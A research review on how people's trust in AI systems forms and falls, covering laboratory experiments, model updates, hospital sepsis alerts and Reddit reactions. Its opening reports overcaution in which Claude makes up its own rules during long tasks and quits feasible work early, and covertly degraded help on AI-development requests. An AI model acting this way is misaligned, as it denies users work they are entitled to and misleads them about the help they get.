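A later episode suggests that trust can fall even among people whose own service never changed. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests to help develop advanced language models. Less than two months earlier, it had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. Users who triggered the limits would get less effective help without being told. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's system card, a long technical document published at launch. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability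 limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible ones on 10 June, after about two days.

In November 2026 users again accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026). He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic's tests confirm that the model sometimes stops too early. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, ended 63 percent of medium-difficulty research sessions without running an experiment.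 Mythos 5.2 also left feasible programming work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1.

Some of the complaints may therefore be right about the behaviour and wrong about the motive. Asking the model does not settle the matter, because a model's apology is not evidence of anything, as Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. He attributes the distrust among people working on advanced AI largely to the hidden limits in June. Anthropic estimates that those limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If both are right, most of the people who now distrust Claude never encountered the limits, and lost trust because of what they learned about the company's intentions. Lee and See list intentions among the bases of trust, alongside a system's past performance.

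## Laboratory experiments on how trust forms and falls

The users in those incidents each saw different errors, and nobody measured their trust. In a laboratory, experimenters can script the AI's answers, so they know exactly how reliable it is, and they can randomly assign people to different sequences of errors. In the simplest experiments, the AI is never updated. It either keeps the same reliability throughout or makes a planned run of errors and then returns to normal.

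On a typical trial, participants read a question, see the AI's advice and decide whether to accept it. In some experiments, they give their own answer before seeing the advice. After deciding, they learn the right answer and sometimes estimate how likely the AI is to be right next time. A session often has 30 to 60 trials, and part of the participants' pay usually depends on their decisions.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used a version of this design with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant received ten questions in each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The "AI" was a script that got 30 percent of the grammar questions right, 60 percent of the travel questions and 90 percent of the picture questions. For each question, participants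 chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer.

People who thought the AI more likely to be right handed it more questions. Among people who thought the AI equally likely to be right, those who were more confident in themselves handed it fewer. Before anyone had seen an answer, each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with an estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 8.4 percentage points higher.

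### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts by a statistical algorithm, by a person, by both or by neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

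Losing confidence after an error can be sensible. Someone who expected an almost perfect algorithm and sees it get one forecast in four wrong should expect less of it. But switching to a person who gets one in three wrong is a mistake. The studies therefore show that people compare algorithms unfairly with humans, but not that their trust in an algorithm falls below its reliability.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) qualifies the result by showing that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Their reluctance therefore depends on whether they can make adjustments as well as on the errors they have seen.

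### How far people move after each outcome

To judge whether people overreact to errors, researchers need a standard for how far one error should move a belief. Biswas and colleagues took theirs from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If a user starts with the estimate *p*₀ and then sees *c* right and *f* wrong answers, her new estimate should be

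(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*),

where *S* is the number of past answers that her initial estimate is worth to her. Suppose she starts at 60 percent with *S* = 10, as if she had already seen six right answers and four wrong ones. One more wrong answer should lower her estimate to 6/11, or 54.5 percent. A right one should raise it to 7/11, or 63.6 percent. To estimate *S*, the experimenters asked participants before each task what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer.

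Reported beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark. The user in the example would lower her estimate by 2.7 points after the error instead of 5.5. If people generally overreacted to an AI's errors, the average change should have been larger than the benchmark.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that this average combines two different kinds of response. In 67.3 percent of trials, participants did not change their reports after learning whether the AI had been right. The slope of reported changes against the benchmark, which would be 1 if participants changed their reports by the full benchmark amount, was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among the reports that changed. Reports changed more often when the outcome was surprising, with the odds of a change nearly four times as high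 when the outcome completely contradicted the participant's estimate as when it matched it.

People's beliefs can change even when their reports do not. Suppose the user who starts at 60 percent follows the benchmark exactly but rounds her reports to the nearest ten. After one right answer her belief rises 3.6 points to 63.6 percent, but she still reports 60. After another it rises 3.0 points to 66.7 percent, and she reports 70. Rounding also makes the slope of 0.949 weak evidence that people learn at the ideal rate once they learn at all, because the slope leaves out the trials on which rounding hid a change in belief and keeps those on which rounding exaggerated it.

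Some participants may not have learned, or may not have bothered to move the slider. Those whose reports never changed in 30 trials received feedback as surprising as everyone else's. At the start of a task, both groups' reports were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy. By the end, the participants who changed their reports had narrowed the gap to 21 points.

### Confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust with bets. Across their experiments, 297 participants each saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so the stated confidence was practically the only clue.

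In the control group, the AI was right about 70 percent of the time. Answers with more than 55 percent confidence were always right, and those with less than 45 percent were always wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, although in the strict sense calibration means that answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time. Another group saw ten of these answers, then five wrong ones given with 70 to 100 percent confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors.

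| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Judgements right | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 87% | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 84% | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 80% | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 72% | 5.8 cents | 84% |

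Participants who had seen the AI make five confident errors were still betting less in the last 20 questions, long after the AI had returned to normal. By then they could again tell its right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as the control group could. A person who is right 90 percent of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent she bets, so betting 1.5 cents less lowers her average gain by 1.2 cents per question.

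The bet is an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants who are certain the AI is wrong will bet as much as those who are certain it is right, so the bet mainly measures how well participants think they can interpret the AI's confidence.

Slow recovery may also be reasonable. By question 40, a participant in the five-error group had seen, on average, about nine right answers and five wrong ones given with a confidence of 70 percent or more. If she weighted them equally, she would expect such an answer to be right about 65 percent of the time. She had no way of knowing that the experimenters had planned the errors and would not repeat them.

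After a single confident error, bets fell by half a cent, which could be chance in a group of 27 people. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that one bad answer destroys trust.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite fault, in which the system gave five right answers with only 10 to 40 percent confidence. Bets fell less than after confident errors, but participants afterwards earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

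### Learning to reinterpret stated confidence

When an AI's confidence is wrong in the same way every time, people can often learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. There were actually equal numbers of each colour and the AI was "right" half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence meant.

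| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. In the reversed version, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants were still right at most 60 percent of the time in the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15 percent did that badly in any other version.

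Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with the formula

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)],

where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right. The number *b* is her baseline trust, and *w* is how much weight she gives to differences in confidence. At the start, a stated 50 percent meant about 65 percent to the average participant. Those with the overconfident AI gradually lowered *b* and raised *w*. At their average values, a stated 60 percent meant about 70 percent to them at first and about 32 percent at the end.

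Participants had to make *w* negative to cope with the reversed AI. Those who failed lowered it only to about zero, which means they learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to interpret it in reverse.

These results help explain the losses in the betting game. Li and Steyvers kept each distortion constant, so a correction that participants learned early remained useful. Dhuliawala and colleagues made the AI overconfident for only a few questions, so anyone who had learned to discount its high confidence misjudged the AI once it returned to normal.

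### Early and late errors

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether the order of a system's errors affects trust. Participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals that a simulated classifier had labelled, 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. Half saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants had to spot the errors themselves, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had studied entomology at university for at least a year.

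The order of correct and wrong labels made a clear difference to trust ratings only among participants with this training, who trusted the classifier more on average when the correct labels came first. Someone who tracked only the share of correct labels so far would also have given higher ratings in that order, averaging about 80 percent over the eight ratings, compared with about 17 percent when the wrong labels came first. The difference alone therefore does not show that early errors have special weight.

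Participants' final responses are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Trained participants who saw the correct labels first gave higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy than those who saw the errors first. Of the 28 trained participants who saw correct labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen, and 11 expressed strong distrust. One noticed that the system had become much better, but by then no longer trusted it. In a final questionnaire, the effect of order just missed statistical significance.

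Biswas and colleagues cite other work, by Schreiner and colleagues, in which people judging a sequence of evidence gave disproportionate weight to the latest outcome. Early errors may matter most when they make users give up on the system, because those users then have little reason to watch for improvement.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

A single error often lowers trust more than a single success raises it, but a perfectly rational user would show the same pattern. Under the Bayesian benchmark, a user who puts the AI's chance of being right at *p* raises that estimate in proportion to 1 − *p* after a right answer and lowers it in proportion to *p* after a wrong one. If she expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time, an error should lower her estimate nine times as much as a success raises it. If her estimate is accurate, she will also see about nine successes for every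 error, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust in a construction robot from 0 to 100. The average rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot delivered material successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. The loss was 1.7 times the gain, but if the ratings are treated as probabilities, a benchmark fitted to the gain predicts a loss of 18.7 points, close to the actual 19.5. The robot also displayed a happy face after its success, so the gain may not be due to performance alone.

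The claim is more interesting if it means that people react more strongly to an error than to an equally surprising success. Li and Steyvers found that people reacted more strongly to whichever outcome was more informative. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed much faster after right answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14).

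In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that the odds of people changing their reported belief were 12 percent lower after a right answer than after an equally surprising wrong one. They note that this small difference might exist because beliefs near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

The clearest support comes from the trained participants in the insect study. The share of correct labels fell from 100 to 47.5 percent for the group that saw one order and rose from 0 to 47.5 percent for the group that saw the other. If trust had tracked this share, it would have changed by almost the same amount in both groups. But trust fell substantially in the first group and rose only slightly in the second.

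Total gains in trust over a session can exceed total losses even when each failure counts more than each success. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) made each failure count 1.5 times as much as each success. When the simulated robot was 90 percent reliable, total losses were still only 13 percent of total gains, because failures were rare. At 30 percent reliability, losses were 53 percent of gains. Failures must then have outnumbered successes, so something else in the model must have limited the losses. The simulation used no human data, and the greater weight of failures was an assumption.

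An AI may also gain no trust when people see it succeed. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. An adviser who made an error lost trust, even though the final schedule was always correct, but an AI that visibly corrected the error did not gain any. The experiment had six groups of about 26 people each, so it could have missed a small gain.

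### Whether lost trust spreads to other tasks

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 62 people a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, and the AI made confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. People therefore distinguished between the subjects, but errors in one still lowered bets in the other by more than half as much.

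Biswas and colleagues found a similar carryover between grammar, travel and picture tasks. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Part of this could be because some people are more optimistic about everything. But the AI's accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' beliefs. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience with the AI in one task affected estimates in the next.

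Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response. This seems too strict, because an AI's performance on one task can be some evidence about its performance on another. Carrying trust over does harm when the tasks differ as much as they did in their study, where an AI could be right on nine questions in ten in one task and three in ten in the next.

The damage can also spread to other systems. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. But it does not always spread from people to machines. In Kim and colleagues' study, trust in the AI assistant stayed fairly stable after the human adviser made errors.

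### Short sessions, small stakes and instant feedback

The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average, the experiment with coloured dots about nine and the insect study about 20. None of them shows what happens to trust overnight or over months of use. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust.

The researchers recruited and paid most participants online, and the stakes were tiny. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct judgement, up to 50 cents. A doctor who could harm a patient might check the AI's advice more often, or might rely on it more because she is short of time, so it is hard to say which way the small stakes distort the results.

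Payment can also tempt people to cheat. Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to earn more. Switching to invented questions prevented this, but left participants with no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Kim and colleagues' participants also had to depend on expert advice, whereas many professionals can partly check what an AI tells them.

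Immediate feedback is probably the greatest difference from ordinary work. In most of these experiments, participants learned within seconds whether the AI had been right, while at work people may find out much later or never. The untrained participants in the insect study had no answer key and could not recognise many of the errors, and they greatly overestimated the accuracy of a classifier that was wrong more often than right. Experiments with instant feedback therefore probably overstate how quickly people notice an AI's errors at work.

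## Laboratory experiments in which the AI changes during use

Experimenters can measure the effect of an update by letting people get used to an AI system and then changing it partway through the session. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the published version of their paper on backward compatibility, uses the box-labelling game described earlier for this purpose. Players completed 150 rounds with an adviser that was right 80 percent of the time until round 75, when the experimenters raised its accuracy to 85 percent.

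The AI's accuracy rose by the same amount for all three groups of players. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same; accuracy can still rise in this case if the AI errs less often inside the boundary. For another, the boundary changed compatibly, so the AI made no errors on boxes where players had learned to trust it. For the third, it changed incompatibly, and the AI began to make errors on boxes that players were used to accepting. Teams did worse with the incompatible update than with no update, even though the new AI was more accurate.

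Bansal and colleagues extrapolated how players would have done with the old AI after round 75. The true loss is larger if players would have improved faster than projected, and smaller if they would have improved more slowly. The differences between the three groups do not depend on the projection.

The task is deliberately abstract. Players have no prior knowledge of the boxes, so they can learn the error boundary only from experience with the AI. A doctor might immediately recognise some of a new model's errors as medically implausible, but she has to track far more features than a player does and learns much later whether the model was right.

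### What an incompatible update costs

Under the game's payoffs, a more accurate adviser can leave a player with less money. In a hypothetical example, the old AI is wrong on 20 of every 100 boxes, and a player has learned to check exactly those 20. The new AI is wrong on 15.

| | Where the errors fall | Earnings with old habits | Earnings once she knows the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | The 20 boxes she checks | $3.20 | $3.20 |
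| Compatible update | 15 of the 20 boxes she checks | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 15 of the 80 boxes she accepts | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, she follows her old habits and accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which earns her 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. She can eventually earn $3.40 with either update, because the AI is now right on 85 boxes, but with the compatible update she loses nothing while she learns.

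With the incompatible update, each box she plays with her old habits costs her 3 cents compared with no update. Each box she plays after learning the new boundary earns her only 0.2 cents more than she would have made without the update, so she needs 15 such boxes to make up for one played with her old habits. She meets her first new error after 6.7 boxes on average, when she is about 20 cents behind. Even if she learned the whole new boundary from that one error, she would recover only about 14 cents in the rest of the 75 rounds. The update could leave her better off over several hundred boxes, but only if the developer did not release another incompatible one before then.

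The AI is still right on 81 percent of the boxes the participant accepts, just above the break-even threshold, so noticing that it now makes mistakes does not help her unless she can also see a pattern in them.

### A sudden fall in quality

Other experimenters made the AI worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) analysed public data from a chess study in which the quality of the AI's help dropped after trial 20. Participants' average performance fell from 0.696 before the drop to 0.208 just after it, then rose to 0.328.

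Liu expresses performance after a change as a share of performance before it. By that measure, these averages fell to 30 percent of the starting level and then rose to 47 percent. Liu also averages the shortfall over time, so a long decline counts for more than a brief one. If the two later periods were equally long, the average shortfall was about 61 percent. Liu defines recovery as a return to 90 percent of the earlier level, which here means a score of 0.626. The data cover only ten trials after the change, too few to tell whether participants would have reached that score.

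A fall in performance does not by itself prove over-reliance. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would also do worse after losing good advice, but on average she would fall only to the level she reaches alone. Any further fall comes from following bad advice. Liu uses participants' unaided performance to check that the decline came from the AI and not from harder problems. The same figures could also be used to separate the effect of losing good advice from that of over-reliance.

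### Unfamiliar cases

An AI can also become less reliable during use because the cases change but the model doesn't. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran randomised experiments that mixed cases familiar to the model with unfamiliar ones. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and in another they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. A researcher can make some defendants unfamiliar to the model by training it on older people and testing it on younger ones.

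In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases and accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. Teams of a person and an AI occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone on these cases. On familiar cases they tended to do worse, as in most earlier studies.

In the profession task, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar biographies, the reverse of the pattern for defendants. People therefore do not seem able to tell reliably when a case is unfamiliar to a model. The lower agreement on unfamiliar defendants does not prove that participants recognised those cases as unfamiliar, because they may have reached a different answer on their own more often.

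Liu and colleagues also let some participants change details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI's help more useful in the tasks about defendants, but their performance did not improve. They were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they overruled the AI.

A direct indication that an input is unusual may work better. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a user study of a score that is low when health data differ from the model's training data. After using the score, participants tried to pick the inputs that would score high. The researchers compared each person's choices with the correct set using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either. Someone who picks ten inputs, eight of which are among the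 correct ten, gets 8/12, or 0.67. The averages were 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for motion data. Participants learned the difference only partly, and they did best with images, where they could see what the data showed.

### Do people assume that an update is an improvement?

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked 280 people to train a simulated agent and judge whether each update had made it better. The agent moved around a grid, scoring points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and wasted steps. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the software then chose the ready-made agent that best matched all their corrections so far. The instructions warned that an update could make the agent worse.

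One group learned only that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, participants who saw the original board kept the older agent 42.0 percent of the time. Those who saw the board where the two agents differed most kept it 72.7 percent of the time. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume an update is an improvement, and that an informative comparison corrects this assumption.

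The evidence that people assume by default that new means better is weaker than the evidence that the comparison helps. In the group without a choice, 74 percent of updates improved the agent's score on the original board and 65 percent improved its average over all boards. At least 9 percent of updates must therefore have helped on the original board but not on average, and these make up at least a quarter of the updates that did not help on average. If the other groups' updates were similar, many people who accepted a harmful update had just watched the new agent do better, and their mistake was generalising from an unrepresentative board rather than assuming that new means better.

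To isolate the assumption that an update is an improvement, experimenters would have to tell people about the update, show them nothing and let them choose whether to accept it. In this experiment, the group that saw nothing could not choose. Expecting improvement was also fairly sensible, since someone who accepted every update would have been right about 65 percent of the time. Participants also had a personal reason for optimism because their own corrections had produced the update. Users of a commercial service usually don't help produce its updates, and they can rarely watch the old and new versions side by side.

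Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether people had understood the change. The groups that saw a comparison rated it about equally, between 4.61 and 4.98 on average, although one group was far better at catching harmful updates. According to Solomon and colleagues, *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) showed that when an update changes a model's explanations, people's impressions of the model's accuracy and consistency also change. Trust could therefore rise or fall after an update that left reliability the same.

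### Why it matters whether users know

A user who does not know that an AI has been updated has good reason to revise their estimate of its accuracy slowly. Suppose a player has accepted 60 answers, all of them right, before an unannounced update, and four of the next 20 are wrong. If she assumes the AI has not changed, she counts all 80 answers and puts its accuracy at 95 percent. If she knows it has changed, she can count only the last 20, which gives 80 percent, exactly the break-even point. Each calculation is correct given what she knows. Announcing the update helps because she then knows which evidence is out of date, provided she does not take the announcement as a promise of fewer errors.

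Records of real conversations suggest that people do start afresh when they know the model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compares how users phrased their requests in their last few sessions with GPT-3.5 and their first few with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, their style had settled, and the measured differences between sessions were close to zero. After the switch, the differences rose to between 0.1 and 0.2, about the level of someone new to chatbots. These users had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment. The records also don't show what they expected or whether they checked the answers.

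### Replacing a language model mid-conversation

No published experiment seems to have replaced a language model while people were using it, although many people now experience updates this way. The closest studies involved simulated users or no users.

In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), one model takes over a conversation from another after four turns. The new model can see the earlier replies and picks up some of their style, especially at the start of its own reply. The researchers also ran the test with a simulated user and checked whether its messages gave any sign that the model had changed. A detector working from those messages ranked a conversation with a change above one without a change 49 to 52 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing (50 percent). A person might have noticed something that the simulated user did not.

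*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examines agents that work on a task over several sessions and switch models in between. When the larger model Qwen3.5-27B took over the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its use of language for checking its work fell nearly to the smaller model's level. Its performance also changed, even when the researchers compared only runs with the same pattern of right and wrong results in earlier sessions. The effect on habits was weaker in web searches, possibly because long documents crowded out the old model's reasoning.

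Such replies may make an update harder to notice in the middle of a task than in a new conversation, because the new model at first resembles the old one. They may also lead users to misjudge the new model. Someone who tries a stronger model on an unfinished project would see some of the old model's weaknesses and might conclude that little had changed. Both predictions need testing with human participants.

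### Over-reliance and under-reliance after a change

Users over-rely on an AI when they do not notice that it has become worse, but if they notice new errors, they may lose trust in everything it does and under-rely on it. In the illustration with the incompatible update, these two mistakes cost almost the same. A player who keeps her old habits earns $0.20 per 100 boxes, and one who gives up on the AI and labels every box herself earns nothing, when either could earn $3.40. A wrong answer costs 16 cents in this illustration, and if it cost more than about 17 cents, giving up would be better than keeping the old habits.

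The mistake people make depends mainly on whether they learn the correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with AI advisers of differing quality. Participants adjusted to an adviser's quality only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The advisers' quality did not change during the experiments, but the result suggests that people without feedback are unlikely to notice a fall in accuracy from 80 to 77 percent.

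Participants' own knowledge gave them some protection against false advice. In conversation, advisers who argued for the truth had an advantage over those who argued for a falsehood, but only when the participant was already confident of the true answer. People who consult an AI because they do not know the answer lack this protection, and often nobody tells them later whether the AI was right.

Feedback helps people see that an AI has got worse, but does not ensure that their trust falls by the right amount. Even when people were told immediately whether each answer was right, 76 percent of the belief reports that Biswas and colleagues analysed changed by less than five percentage points. People can also adjust too much. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a language model trained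 for the task. Between two sets of ten reviews, some participants practised finding faults in the model's advice and explanations, and learned after each example whether the advice had been right. Those who met the model's weaknesses early in the practice underestimated it and relied on it less afterwards, although He and colleagues had expected the practice to improve people's judgement of when to rely on it.

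The AI in that experiment never changed. Its advice was wrong in four of the eight practice examples because the researchers wanted to show the model's strengths and weaknesses equally. Anyone who took those examples as typical would have underestimated the model, which was right more than half the time. A user who sees a cluster of new errors after an update is in a similar position. She has seen a small sample in which errors stand out, and needs to work out whether the problem affects the whole system or one kind of task.

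Being more cautious about every answer does not solve this. In Liu's analysis of data on judgements about art, participants who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. To avoid both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, people have to become more cautious about only the affected cases, which again requires a pattern they can recognise.

The doctor in the earlier example would probably make both mistakes in turn. At first she would keep trusting the new model, because she learns that it was wrong about an elderly patient only when that patient returns to hospital. After several such cases, she might correctly conclude that it is worse with elderly patients, or she might conclude that it is worse in general and double-check younger patients needlessly.

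## Observation of deployed systems and their users

Outside the laboratory, usually nobody asks people how much they trust an AI system before and after it changes, so researchers have to work from surveys, or from hospital logs and forum posts that people produced for other reasons.

### Sepsis alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score is high. In spring 2020 the pandemic abruptly changed which patients it scored. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, counting at most one per patient per day.

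| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share had stayed at 9 or 10 percent for the eight weeks before the first case, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the rise. Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer but sicker patients. If the missing patients had generated no alerts and nothing else had changed, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14 percent, which accounts for a little under half of the rise to 21 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from changes in the patients who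 remained or arrived.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, and the change varied more among smaller ones.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate, and the number of alerts cannot show this, as in the earlier example of the coughing patients. A separate study of the same model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), found that sepsis occurred in 7 percent of 38,455 hospital stays. Suppose that 7 percent of patients have sepsis, and that a model flags half of them and 6 percent of everyone else. The model flags about 9 percent of all patients,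 and 39 percent of its alerts are right. If the share of patients flagged rises to 21 percent because more patients have sepsis, 81 percent of the alerts are right. If it rises to 21 percent because more patients without sepsis resemble those who have it, only 17 percent are right. Nurses should trust an alert more than before in the first case and less in the second, although they would see the same number of alerts in both.

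The nurses' complaints do not measure trust either. A nurse may think each alert is as likely to be right as before but not have time to respond to them all. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals designed many of their responses to alerts with bacterial sepsis in mind, so even a correct alert might not have led to suitable care for a Covid-19 patient.

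The pause also ended everyone's reliance on the alerts at once, whatever individual nurses thought of them. Wong and colleagues did not ask nurses how likely an alert was to be right or record what the nurses did after each one.

The case shows that users can force a quick response to a change in the data when the change is easy to see. A nurse notices extra alerts during a single shift. If the model had instead begun to miss more cases of sepsis, nurses would have received fewer alerts and had much less reason to complain.

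### Two chatbot updates on Reddit

People who use chatbots often discuss updates in public, so researchers can compare what they write before and after a change. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues did this for two updates in a 2026 study in Nature Human Behaviour. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*.

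One update was to Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that had joined in before the update now answered "let's change the subject". The other update was in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o with it in ChatGPT.

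A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Course of the reaction | Above the earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days | Peaked at once and fell faster, but stayed above the earlier level |
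| Main emotions | Sadness | Anger and surprise |
| Announced in advance | No | Yes |

The share of negative posts can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forum has 130 negative posts and 870 others in the month before an update. If upset users then post more and the number of other posts stays the same, 403 extra negative posts would raise the negative share from 13 to 38 percent, and a fairly small group could write them. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that people who post on Reddit are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users. He expects the average person to react in the same direction but less strongly, though the forum data cannot be used to test this.

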